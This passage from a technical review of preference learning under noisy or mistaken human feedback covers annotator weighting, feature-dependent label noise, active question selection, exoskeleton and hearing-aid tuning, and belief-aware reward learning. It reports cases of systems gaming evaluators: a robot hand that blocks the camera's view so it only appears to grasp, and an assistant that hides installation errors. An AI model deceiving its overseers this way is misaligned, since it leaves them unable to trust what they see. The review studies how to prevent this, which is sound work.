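6. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by ½(1 + tanh(s/c)), where c is a constant that sets how quickly the weight rises with agreement.

Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 vote for the first answer, and two with scores of 0.5 vote for the second. The first answer has two thirds of the weighted vote, so the agreement is 0.08. With c = 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.54. It would get 0.88 if the annotators were unanimous and 0.5 if the weighted vote were evenly split.

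These weights discount doubtful answers less than the description of the method suggests. The formula never gives a weight below one half, so a pair on which reliable annotators split evenly still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. In the agreement step, someone who votes at random among three options scores one third. The average score in one of the two datasets was 0.65, so a guesser's vote still counts about half as much as an average annotator's, whereas the log-odds weights in Dawid and Skene's method would give it zero weight. When all the annotators are fooled by the same polished mistake, they agree completely, and the pair gets the highest possible weight.

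Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two related training methods, using two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets with several votes per pair. They measured how often automated judges preferred the models' answers to those of older GPT-4 models. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and slightly lowered the other four. With DPO, one model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on that benchmark was from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the same model had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so RGPO reversed only part of the drop caused by that training.

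Most of the benefit seems to come from the labels rather than the weights. In the DPO example, removing the agreement weights lowered the win rate from 46.6% to 45.4%, while removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, below ordinary DPO. The estimates raised the share of pairs classed as ties, and therefore dropped, from 12% to 29%. Just dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about gave a win rate of 45.2%, so a simpler filter can achieve much of RGPO's gain on this benchmark.

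The reliability scores also need caution, because many of the lowest belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs. Those scores are poor estimates and don't show that the people did bad work. The second dataset didn't record who gave each vote, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position on the list as one annotator. They found consistent differences between positions, but a position's score can't be used to identify a careless person.

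### Mistakes that follow the features of the options

The methods that assume every answer is equally likely to be flipped do worst when mistakes cluster on particular pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with a simulated teacher whose errors depended on what it was comparing. The table gives the final scores of a simulated running robot, averaged over five runs.

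| Pairs that the teacher gets wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model scores closest | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that combine both | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME flags answers that the reward model considers unlikely. When the model scores two clips almost equally, it gives either answer about the same probability, so a wrong one passes the filter. Random mistakes on similar pairs tend to contradict each other, and the model learns from the correct majority. But if the teacher gets all the close pairs wrong, the mistakes are consistent, and the model learns them as a pattern.

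A constant correction also fails here. Suppose people guess on one pair in five and answer the rest correctly, which gives an overall flip rate of 10%. Correcting every pair for a 10% flip rate leaves the guessed pairs unchanged, because their answers are split evenly and there is no margin to restore. On the other pairs, it turns a 95% preference into an impossible 106%.

At a 10% error rate, the clustered mistakes did more damage than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons across three robots, and the four exceptions all involved a walking robot. Scores varied widely from run to run. The teacher also made more mistakes on the closest pairs than a real guesser would, getting all of them wrong instead of half. Still, RIME often failed to beat methods with no protection against mistakes. It was not the best of the four methods in 94% of conditions on the running task, and in 63% and 56% of conditions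 on the other two robots.

Clustered mistakes can also be less harmful than random ones. Li and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher with small AI models that compared images of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest was wrong 46% of the time, almost as bad as guessing, yet the learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same number of mistakes were spread at random. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images where the pole stood at nearly the same angle, so a wrong answer did little harm. A developer can therefore tell little about the harm from a flip rate without knowing which pairs it applies to.

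### Users whose errors fade

People may judge better as they get used to a system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, work out how much that helps. In each round the learner shows two options and the user picks one. The choice depends on the difference in utility plus an error of any kind, random or systematic, whose size in round t is at most

C t^(ρ−1)

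where C is a constant and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.5, the limit on the error falls to 1% of its initial size by round 10,000. With ρ at 0.75 it falls to 10%, and with ρ at 1 it never falls.

They measure the learner by its regret, which adds up over all the rounds how far the options it showed fell short of the best one. For T rounds and d adjustable settings, they prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

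d × max(√T, T^ρ)

and they give a method that matches this limit apart from logarithmic factors. The √T part is the price of learning from comparisons at all, since even a user who sees everything answers with some randomness. The T^ρ part reflects the user's errors added up over all the rounds. If errors fade quickly enough for ρ to be 0.5 or less, they don't change how fast regret grows. Over 10,000 rounds with ρ at 0.75, the second part is 1,000 and the first is 100, so the errors dominate. Halving the average regret per round then takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when ρ is 0.5.

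The limit has the same form as those already known for arbitrary errors, which suggests that fading errors are no easier to handle than the same total amount of error spread in any pattern. The authors call this a hint, because the earlier results concern somewhat different problems. In their proof, the errors need only be large enough to hide the difference between two users who want opposite things, and small errors can do that when the options are nearly equal.

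The designer needs to know ρ to use the matching method. Otherwise, the designer must choose between faster learning and greater tolerance for errors. The fast version tolerates errors only with ρ up to 0.75. Slowing the learning down raises that limit to nearly 0.875, but regret can then grow as T^0.75 even if the user makes no such errors. Over 10,000 rounds, that is ten times the fast version's √T.

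These results assume that utility has a single peak and falls away from it in a regular curve, and the authors tested them only on simulated users. They also apply only to people who improve with experience, and experience with hearing aids did not predict how small a change listeners could hear. For a user whose errors don't fade, ρ is 1 and the bound allows regret to grow in every round.

### What discounting cannot recover

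Every method in this section changes how much a recorded answer counts, or in which direction. None of them helps when people are guessing, because the answers then carry no information about their preferences. At a flip rate of 50%, the corrected loss divides by zero, signed trust settles at zero, and the trimmed fit keeps some guesses and discards others.

Weighting can also fail when the answers are consistent. In Lang and colleagues' backup example, the user can't tell full copies from partial ones, so no weighting of the answers will give the full copy a higher score, however carefully the user answers. To score it higher, the learner would need to model what the user believed about the hidden outcome or show the user more of it.

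Discarding an answer also doesn't leave the learner neutral. A reward model still has to score the replies about South Africa's president, and if the developer removes the votes of annotators who didn't know the answer, the model scores those replies using what it learned from other questions. That may be the same preference for short, confident replies. Even removing every vote that rested on tone doesn't give the model any information about who the president is.

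## Asking questions that users can answer

A preference learner that chooses its own questions can avoid many doubtful answers instead of correcting for them afterwards. In this approach, called active learning, the learner estimates before each question which pair of options would provide the most information. This is not always the pair whose outcome is least certain. The outcome may be uncertain because the learner has too little data about the user's preferences, in which case the answer will help. But it may also be uncertain because the options are nearly equal for this user, who will then guess, and the answer will provide almost no information.

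*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The user's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half the range. But few people could see the difference between those two speeds.

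The example is aimed at volume removal, a popular method that picks the question expected to rule out the most possible preferences. A question's score depends on how evenly the learner expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, because the user is equally likely to choose either one. In practice the method works because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a more useful question.

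### Information gain

The remedy is to subtract the uncertainty that comes from guessing:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the utilities)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the utilities, averaged over all the utilities it considers possible. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain.

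Suppose the user's utility falls by one unit for each metre per second away from their preferred speed, and β = 1. The table compares two questions for a robot that has no information yet about that speed.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if utilities were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

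A perfectly reliable answer to either question would show whether the user's preferred speed is above or below 5. But a user would answer the first question correctly only about 55% of the time, while most users would find the second easy. An answer to the second question therefore provides about 100 times as much information.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions for each task, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely with these questions to report that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from them.

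The method depends on an accurate model of how well the user can judge. A robot that assumed β = 20 would expect 0.86 bits of information from the question about 4.9 and 5.1, and would keep asking such questions long after the user had started guessing.

The same calculation gives a stopping rule. The designer sets a minimum information gain for each question, and the robot stops when no question meets its minimum. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal for their objective, because later questions can't be expected to gain more than the best one available now. Once the robot knows that the preferred speed lies between 4 and 6, for example, no pair of speeds gains more than 0.19 bits, so a minimum of 0.2 bits would end the session. Choosing the minimum is hard because the designer has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the user's time.

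### Larger steps, longer samples and repeats

Comparing two settings well to either side of the current one can reveal an error that the user would rarely notice when comparing neighbouring settings. The hearing-aid user in the earlier drift example picks the best gain over one 10 dB away 75% of the time. Suppose this user needs 3 dB more than the current setting. If the system offers the current setting and one 1 dB louder, the user picks the better one 51% of the time, and the system needs about 3,600 answers for a reliable majority. If it offers settings 8 dB below and 8 dB above the current one, the user picks the better one 74% of the time, and nine answers are enough.

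This method has two drawbacks. The user has to listen to two settings that are both worse than the current one. It also assumes that utility falls equally fast on both sides of the best setting. If too loud is worse than too quiet, the user may choose the quieter option even when the best setting is slightly louder than the current one.

Longer samples also help users judge, up to a point. In *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, listeners compared passages of speech lasting 2, 4 or 6 seconds. Each person judged 390 pairs, in which the second passage had its gain raised, lowered or left unchanged in one of three frequency bands. The table gives the average preference threshold, which is the smallest change that listeners reliably judged "better" or "worse".

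| Change in gain | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies, increase | 5.5 dB | 3.9 dB | 3.0 dB |
| Low frequencies, decrease | 6.0 dB | 4.7 dB | 4.7 dB |
| Middle frequencies, increase | 6.0 dB | 4.7 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Middle frequencies, decrease | 9.8 dB | 8.0 dB | 7.1 dB |
| High frequencies, increase | 9.4 dB | 7.8 dB | 6.5 dB |
| High frequencies, decrease | 12.3 dB | 12.5 dB | 11.6 dB |

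With longer passages, thresholds fell significantly for every change except the high-frequency cut. Most of the benefit came by 4 seconds. The share of changes that a typical listener judged consistently rose from 67% at 2 seconds to 75% at 4, and stayed there at 6. The researchers doubt that even longer passages would help much, because listeners must remember the first passage while they hear the second. Even at 6 seconds, the thresholds were far above the 1 dB steps available to audiologists.

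Longer samples reduce the number of answers needed more than they reduce listening time. For low-frequency increases, the threshold with 6-second samples was a little over half the threshold with 2-second samples. If sensitivity improved by the same factor, the learner would need about 3.4 times fewer answers to detect a small difference, but each passage would take three times as long to play, so total listening time would fall only slightly. For increases in the other two bands, the number of answers needed would only halve, so total listening time would rise.

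Repeating a question brings diminishing returns. If the user is right 75% of the time, the first answer is expected to provide 0.19 bits of information and the second 0.14. After two matching answers, a third is expected to provide only 0.07. A learner that maximises information gain will therefore switch to another question as soon as that question is expected to provide more.

### Letting users say "no difference"

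A learner can also let users say that they see no difference, provided it has a model of when they will say so. The Rao–Kupper model extends the Bradley–Terry model to ties. With β = 1, its formulas are

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(δ − (u_A − u_B)))

P(no difference) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A over B) × P(B over A)

where δ is the margin that an option must overcome before the user is likely to choose it. Bıyık and colleagues use the same formulas, which they credit to a 1977 paper by K. Krishnan, and set δ to 1 in their simulations. A user with that margin who compares two equal options says "no difference" 46% of the time. If A is better by 1, the user picks A 50% of the time, B 12% of the time, and otherwise says "no difference". When δ is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns. If the exponent is multiplied by β and β becomes very large, the answers follow Luce's semiorder,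 with a preference only when the gap exceeds δ.

Letting users answer "no difference" need not reduce the information the learner gets. Suppose one option is better by 1 and the learner doesn't know which. A user who is forced to choose picks the better option 73% of the time, which gives the learner 0.16 bits. If the user can also answer "no difference" and δ = 1, the choices they do make are right 81% of the time, and the question gives 0.18 bits on average. But a cautious user with δ = 3 would say "no difference" 86% of the time, and the average would drop to 0.06 bits. The learner therefore needs to estimate δ for each user, and Bıyık and colleagues describe how.

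A tie can also hide two strong preferences. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 20 people with hearing loss liked two hearing-aid settings equally overall. When the researchers asked about particular qualities, participants favoured one for understanding speech and the other for comfort. A learner that recorded only the overall result would treat the settings as interchangeable, even though the users would have wanted to switch between them.

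### Tuning an exoskeleton in 20 to 40 trials

Three studies of Atalante, a powered exoskeleton, illustrate these choices when participants have to walk before each answer. Atalante moves the legs of people who can't walk by themselves. Its users don't have to exert themselves, so metabolic rate is a poor indicator of which gait they prefer, and the researchers asked about comfort instead. All the participants were able-bodied.

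Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, introduced an algorithm called COSPAR. In their main experiment, it chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, about 7 millimetres apart. The researchers based the spacing on what users could distinguish. Each of three people completed 20 trials:

1. COSPAR draws one plausible set of utilities from its current beliefs and picks the step length that is best under that set.
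2. The user walks for as long as they need to form an opinion.
3. The user says whether this gait was better or worse than the previous one, or states no preference. COSPAR doesn't ask about earlier gaits, because users had trouble remembering more than two.
4. The user may suggest a longer or shorter step, and COSPAR records the suggested gait as preferred to the one just tried.
5. COSPAR updates its beliefs, assuming that similar step lengths have similar utilities.

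The first step favours gaits that are probably good, with some variety while COSPAR's estimates are still uncertain. This spares the user many uncomfortable gaits, but it is not designed to make the questions easy to answer. As COSPAR narrows down the best step length, it tends to offer gaits that are harder to tell apart.

After the 20 trials, each person walked with the step lengths that COSPAR rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing the ratings. All three people's rankings matched COSPAR's, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening at random. This shows that COSPAR had learned the broad shape of each person's preferences, but not that the top-rated step length was better than slightly shorter or longer ones, which would have been a much harder test.

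Suggested corrections improved learning in every simulation, but the simulations computed each suggestion from the slope of the true utility function. A real user who asks for a longer step is guessing about a gait they haven't tried. For this reason, COSPAR can give suggestions less weight than comparisons.

COSPAR becomes too slow with many parameters because it tracks the utility of every combination, and six parameters with ten values each have a million combinations. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) solved this with LineCoSpar, which considers only the gaits the user has already tried or suggested and those along one line in the parameter space. Each trial uses a new line, drawn in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility.

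Six people new to exoskeletons each tested 30 gaits in about an hour, after an hour of setup. In an unannounced check, each person then compared the gait that LineCoSpar rated best with four random ones. Four people preferred LineCoSpar's choice every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. Its choices therefore won 20 of 24 comparisons, a good result for so few trials. But any gait better than five sixths of the alternatives would be expected to win as often against random ones, so the test doesn't show how close LineCoSpar came to the best gait.

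Both algorithms discard "no preference" answers. Under the Rao–Kupper model, these answers are evidence that the two gaits have similar utilities, so keeping them would help determine whether further tuning is worthwhile.

### Ratings that carry more and err more

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to map how a person felt about the whole range of gaits, not just find the best one. Their algorithm chooses gaits by information gain and asks the user to compare each gait with the previous one and rate it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". The algorithm also uses the ratings to avoid gaits that make the user feel unsafe, since it stops testing those it predicts will be "very bad".

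A choice among four ratings can carry up to two bits, twice as much as a choice between two options, but errors can erase this advantage. Suppose the four ratings are equally likely, and a user gives the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Each rating then carries 0.40 bits, less than the 0.53 bits from a comparison that the user gets right 90% of the time. More categories would increase the maximum information per rating, but Li and colleagues kept to four because finer distinctions require more thought and make the labels less reliable. They expected even these ratings to be noisier than comparisons, because a user must remember every earlier gait to rate consistently.

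Three people each tried 30 gaits out of 1,750, then ten more that the researchers used, without telling them, to check the algorithm's predictions. Most predicted ratings fell within one category of the person's own. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because always predicting "neutral" would also be within one category unless the person said "very bad", and the researchers left out gaits that they expected to get that rating. Li and colleagues name the high noise in the ratings as a limitation but did not measure it. They suggest that it may depend on a user's experience and on the order of the gaits.

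### Recent work on choosing questions

Information gain is harder to calculate for a reward model built from a large neural network, because the learner has to consider many versions of the model that fit the answers so far. One common shortcut is to train several reward models and ask about the pair whose winner they disagree about most. This can again lead to questions about near-ties, since models that score two options almost equally may still disagree about which one wins. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead tracks the model's uncertainty along a few directions in which its parameters can vary. The learner can then draw many plausible models with little computation and calculate information gain with the full formula. On simulated control tasks, this method needed no more comparisons than the alternatives and ran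 much faster.

The best rule for choosing questions may also depend on how noisy the answers are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studied rankings built from paired comparisons, a method teachers use to mark essays. In its simulations, a rule based on the uncertainty of each pair's outcome gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise, it did worse than a rule that chose comparisons likely to spread the items' estimated scores apart relative to the remaining uncertainty. So asking about uncertain pairs can work well when judges are fairly reliable, but a designer has to know roughly how reliable they are.

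At moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses, and the ranking barely changed. This leaves 70% of the margin in each comparison, so by the earlier formula the learner needs about twice as many answers for the same reliability. A project with comparisons to spare can tolerate this, but a person testing 20 gaits can't supply the extra answers.

A learner can choose the form of a question as well as its content. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot request approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstration, weighing what it expects to learn against the effort for the user. But they assume that every answer is accurate. When two actions are equally safe, their simulated user picks one at random, and the robot then marks the other as unacceptable. With real users, such a robot would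 rule out actions based on guesses.

### What asking costs

Even easy questions take time. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023), 30 people compared ten strengths of noise reduction, a hearing-aid feature that can reduce background noise but may distort speech. Each person made 180 comparisons, which took about an hour and a half. Two others quit early because they heard no difference. Long sessions also tire users, who then make more mistakes, so their last answers may be less informative than the learner predicts.

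Houben and colleagues found that a clinic could ask far fewer questions if it offered fewer settings. Their participants fell into three groups, preferring no noise reduction, a medium amount or a strong amount. When the researchers drew random samples from the recorded answers, 10 to 20 comparisons, which would take five to ten minutes, were enough to correctly place most people in the "none" and "strong" groups almost every time. For five people, mostly in the medium group, the chance of a correct placement never reached 50%. These success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the sampled answers had also helped to define the groups. The researchers suggest using about 15 comparisons and choosing the medium setting when the result is unclear.

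Widely spaced settings leave a larger error, but closely spaced ones help only if the learner can tell which is better. If the learner knows the shape of the utility function, it can narrow the search by comparing widely spaced options. Otherwise, it can find the best setting only to within the smallest difference the user can notice, so the user cannot confirm a smaller correction by trying it.

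Requests for corrections may also lower users' trust. Each one draws attention to something the system did badly, and a user who has corrected a robot's path ten times may conclude that it is incompetent, even if it is improving. If the user then stops answering, or starts correcting things that were fine, the extra questions will have hurt learning more than they helped.

Choosing easy questions does not prevent confident mistakes. In Lang and colleagues' software example, the user preferred a hidden failure to a logged one 88% of the time. A learner that measured ease by how predictably users choose would rate this question highly, and each answer would increase its confidence in the wrong conclusion. Interpreting those answers correctly would require information about what the user thought had happened.

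## Interpreting feedback through what the user believed

In an early experiment on learning from human comparisons, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball. Evaluators repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

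The evaluators thought they were watching a grasp, so their approval is evidence that they value grasping. A learner that takes this approval at face value instead concludes that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. It could infer the correct preference from the hand's true position and a belief model, which describes what the evaluators believed after seeing each clip.

Suppose an evaluator who sees the hand covering the ball is 90% sure that it has grasped it. Call the utility of a grasp g and the utility of hovering h, and set the utility of a hand well away from the ball to zero. If g is 1 and h is 0, the ambiguous clip has an apparent value of 0.9, and a standard learner concludes that hovering is worth 0.9. A learner with the belief model concludes only that

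0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9

which is true when g = 1 and h = 0. Unfortunately, it is also true when g = 0 and h = 9, in which case the evaluator cares nothing for grasping and loves hovering. More comparisons between the same two kinds of clip would not help, because they would only confirm the 0.9.

The learner needs a clip in which the evaluator can plainly see that the hand has the ball. If that clip has an apparent value of 1, then g is 1, and h must be 0.

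### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their Theorem 5.2 assumes that the learner has unlimited comparisons and knows exactly how the user forms beliefs and how those beliefs lead to choices. Even then, the feedback determines the user's utilities only up to a harmless constant and an "ambiguity" that may not be harmless.

To state the theorem, they arrange the user's beliefs in a matrix B with a row for each thing the user might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. Each entry is the probability that the user gives to that event after that observation. If G is the list of true utilities, then BG is the list of apparent values. Another list of utilities G̃ would produce exactly the same choices if and only if

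G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the utilities that leaves all the apparent values the same. In the robot example without the clear clip, adding 9 to the utility of hovering and subtracting 1 from the utility of grasping is such a change, since 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.

The other part, im Γ, limits which changes are possible. Lang and colleagues assume that each state of the world has a fixed value and that the utility of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its states, with later states possibly counting for less. The matrix Γ computes these sums, and im Γ contains every list of utilities it can produce. Suppose a user can see how many backups ran today but not whether a single backup ran in the morning or the evening. If any list of utilities were possible, the learner could not rule out that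 the user loves morning backups and hates evening ones. If a backup has the same value whenever it runs, the learner can infer how the user values both from a comparison of one backup with none.

The two software-installation examples differ in this respect. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean either a quiet success or no attempt. Only one pattern of changes would leave the user's answers the same, and no assignment of values to states produces that pattern, so the feedback determines the utilities without ambiguity.

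The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The feedback reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the user thinks they are equally likely, the learner can add x to the value of a success with error messages off, subtract x from the value of an ordinary success, and still predict every answer correctly. When the installation works half the time, any x above 0.5 makes hiding errors look like the better policy.

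### Testing a learner that knows the user's beliefs

Lang and colleagues tested this on a simulated user. They gave a reward model the user's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, then computed the policy with the highest score.

| Example | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
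| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Installs with verbose output | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the standard learner in none. The theory explains both NumPy successes. It also predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, so Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. They also construct an example in which some utilities that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would. A belief-aware learner therefore needs either a way to choose among the utilities that fit the feedback or a way to act cautiously when they disagree.

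A real learner would know the user's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the belief matrix causes only a small error in the utilities. The error in the utilities is at most the size of the belief error, multiplied by the size of the true utilities and by a factor that grows as the user's beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity.

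That factor can be large. In the robot example with the clear clip, suppose the learner models evaluators as 80% sure of a grasp when they are really 90% sure. It then solves 0.8 + 0.2h = 0.9 and gives hovering a value of 0.5, half that of a real grasp. If evaluators were 50% sure and the learner modeled them as 40% sure, the same ten-point error would give hovering a value of 0.17. The correction is most fragile when the illusion is most convincing, because the evaluators' answers then contain very little information about hovering.

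The learner also has to know what really happened. That is easy in a simulator, but a chatbot has to guess much of its user's situation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* studies learners that estimate these hidden facts, and finds that the benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are and how much preference data there is. Mistakes about the world and about the user's beliefs could both distort what the learner infers from the same feedback.

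### Beliefs about features

Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

Suppose a user judges programs by whether they work and whether they contain a security hole. The user can spot a hole in a ten-line program but not in a thousand-line one, where they always assume a 10% chance of a hole. If the learner models utility as depending on these two features, it can infer how much the user dislikes holes from their choices between short programs. It can then lower the score of a long program that contains a hole, even though the user never noticed it. If each program had a separate utility, the learner could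 infer nothing about long programs from comparisons between short ones.

This works when the belief model is complete, meaning that any two sets of feature values that explain the user's feedback equally well also give the same utilities. The model above is complete because the user sometimes sees a hole. If the user could never spot one and always assumed a 10% chance of a hole, their dislike of holes would lower every program's apparent value equally, and comparisons would not reveal it.

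Lang and Forré then relax the requirement that the belief model be exactly correct. One belief model covers another if, whatever the user's values are, a single set of feature values lets it reproduce both the true utilities and the apparent values. Suppose the user thinks only of "security holes", while the learner's model separates holes in the login code from holes elsewhere. The learner's model covers the user's as long as its probabilities for the two kinds add up to the user's probability of a hole, because it can give both kinds the same value. A model that lumped holes together with untidy formatting would not cover the user's model.

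Their result is that a complete model that covers the true one is good enough. The argument is short:

1. The learner finds feature values that explain the user's choices.
2. Because its model covers the true one, some set of feature values gives both the correct apparent values and the correct utilities.
3. The learner's set and this correct set produce the same apparent values, apart from a constant.
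4. Because the model is complete, they also produce the same utilities, so the learner's utilities are correct.

The two conditions are in tension because a model with more features is more likely to cover the user's model but needs more varied feedback to be complete. If the user has only spotted security holes in login code, a model with one feature for all holes can learn their value, but a model that separates login holes from other holes cannot learn how bad the others are.

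To obtain enough features, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large models such as those behind chatbots, which already represent many concepts that people use. A developer would adapt one to produce two descriptions of each output, one of what the system did and one of what the user would believe it did. The learner would estimate the value of each feature from the user's choices, using the description of the user's beliefs. It would then score outputs by applying those values to the description of what the system did.

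Lang and Forré call this proposal preliminary and did not test it. It depends on the foundation model representing people's mistaken beliefs, including mistakes the model itself does not make. It also requires utility to be close to a weighted sum of the represented features. It would be hard to check whether the resulting model covers a real user's beliefs, since the developer doesn't know those beliefs. Predicting people's choices well would not show that it does, because the theorem is about utilities that fit every choice and are still wrong.

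### What people think the system can do

The evaluators of the robot hand were wrong about something that had already happened. People can also be wrong about what a system will do next, as in the cliff-road example from Dandekar and colleagues. In their model of preferences, a person compares two behaviours partly by how well they expect the system to perform after each one.

Suppose a passenger values the time saved by the cliff road at 1 and a fall at −100. A passenger who expects perfect driving values the cliff road at 1 more than the safe road. If the car falls 5% of the time, the cliff road is in fact worth about 4 less than the safe road. A learner given this passenger's expectations can infer how much they value the time saved, but not how much they would mind falling. They gave a fall no chance of happening, so how bad it would be did not affect their choice. In Lang and colleagues'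 matrix, the column for a fall would contain only zeros.

Dandekar and colleagues, whose priming experiment showed that such expectations can change people's comparisons, also prove a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be. The limit depends on the gap between the person's beliefs about the system and an ideal set of beliefs. Assuming the system will act perfectly is often not ideal. In their simulations, a system trained by people who assumed this often did worse than one trained by people who expected mistakes. A developer could therefore tell annotators how capable the system is, which may be easier than estimating what each annotator assumed. But the system's abilities change during training, so the developer would have to keep the description up to date.

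### What annotators know

Developers can apply a simpler version of the same idea to annotators who judge written answers. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's judgment is likely to match their true preference, given what they know.

Such an adjustment could be treated as a small model of what annotators believe. Suppose annotators value a correct answer at 3 more than a wrong one, and every extra 100 words at 0.5. They can judge length but know little about the subject, so on average they give a correct answer a 60% chance of being correct and a wrong answer a 40% chance. The apparent advantage of correctness is then 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. A standard reward model fitted to their feedback values correctness at 0.6, so it scores a wrong answer with 200 extra words, which add 1.0,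 above a correct one. A learner given the 20-point gap divides 0.6 by 0.2, recovers the 3, and scores the correct answer higher.

A single flip rate for all answers could not do this, because correcting for it would increase the values of correctness and length together, and the long wrong answer would still score higher. The adjustment has to account for which qualities the annotators can judge.

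The paper tested its method where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, and found that the resulting preference models valued factual accuracy and other important qualities more than models from existing methods did. Valuing accuracy more is the right direction, but a method that underestimated annotators' knowledge would have the same effect, and perhaps take it too far. In the example, a learner that assumed a gap of 10 points instead of 20 would value correctness at 6. If annotators had no idea which answer was correct, the gap would be zero, and the learner could not work out from their feedback how much they valued correctness.

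### Telling preferences from mistakes

All of these methods need a model of the user's beliefs or knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot estimate this model from the same behaviour that it uses to estimate utilities.

They first divide behaviour into a person's utilities and a "planner" that turns those utilities into actions. The planner covers everything about how the person decides, including biases, false beliefs and slips. The learner sees only the actions.

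They then make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any remaining uncertainty is therefore not due to a lack of data.

Even so, any utilities fit the behaviour if the learner is free to assume any planner. A patient who picks lens A over lens B every time may prefer A and choose well, may have no preference and pick A out of habit, or may prefer B and always choose the worse lens. All three explanations predict the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that acts on one of them can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

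Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations add almost nothing to that minimum:

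- The person has no preferences and simply acts this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always picks the most valued action.
- The person values doing anything else, and always picks the least valued action.

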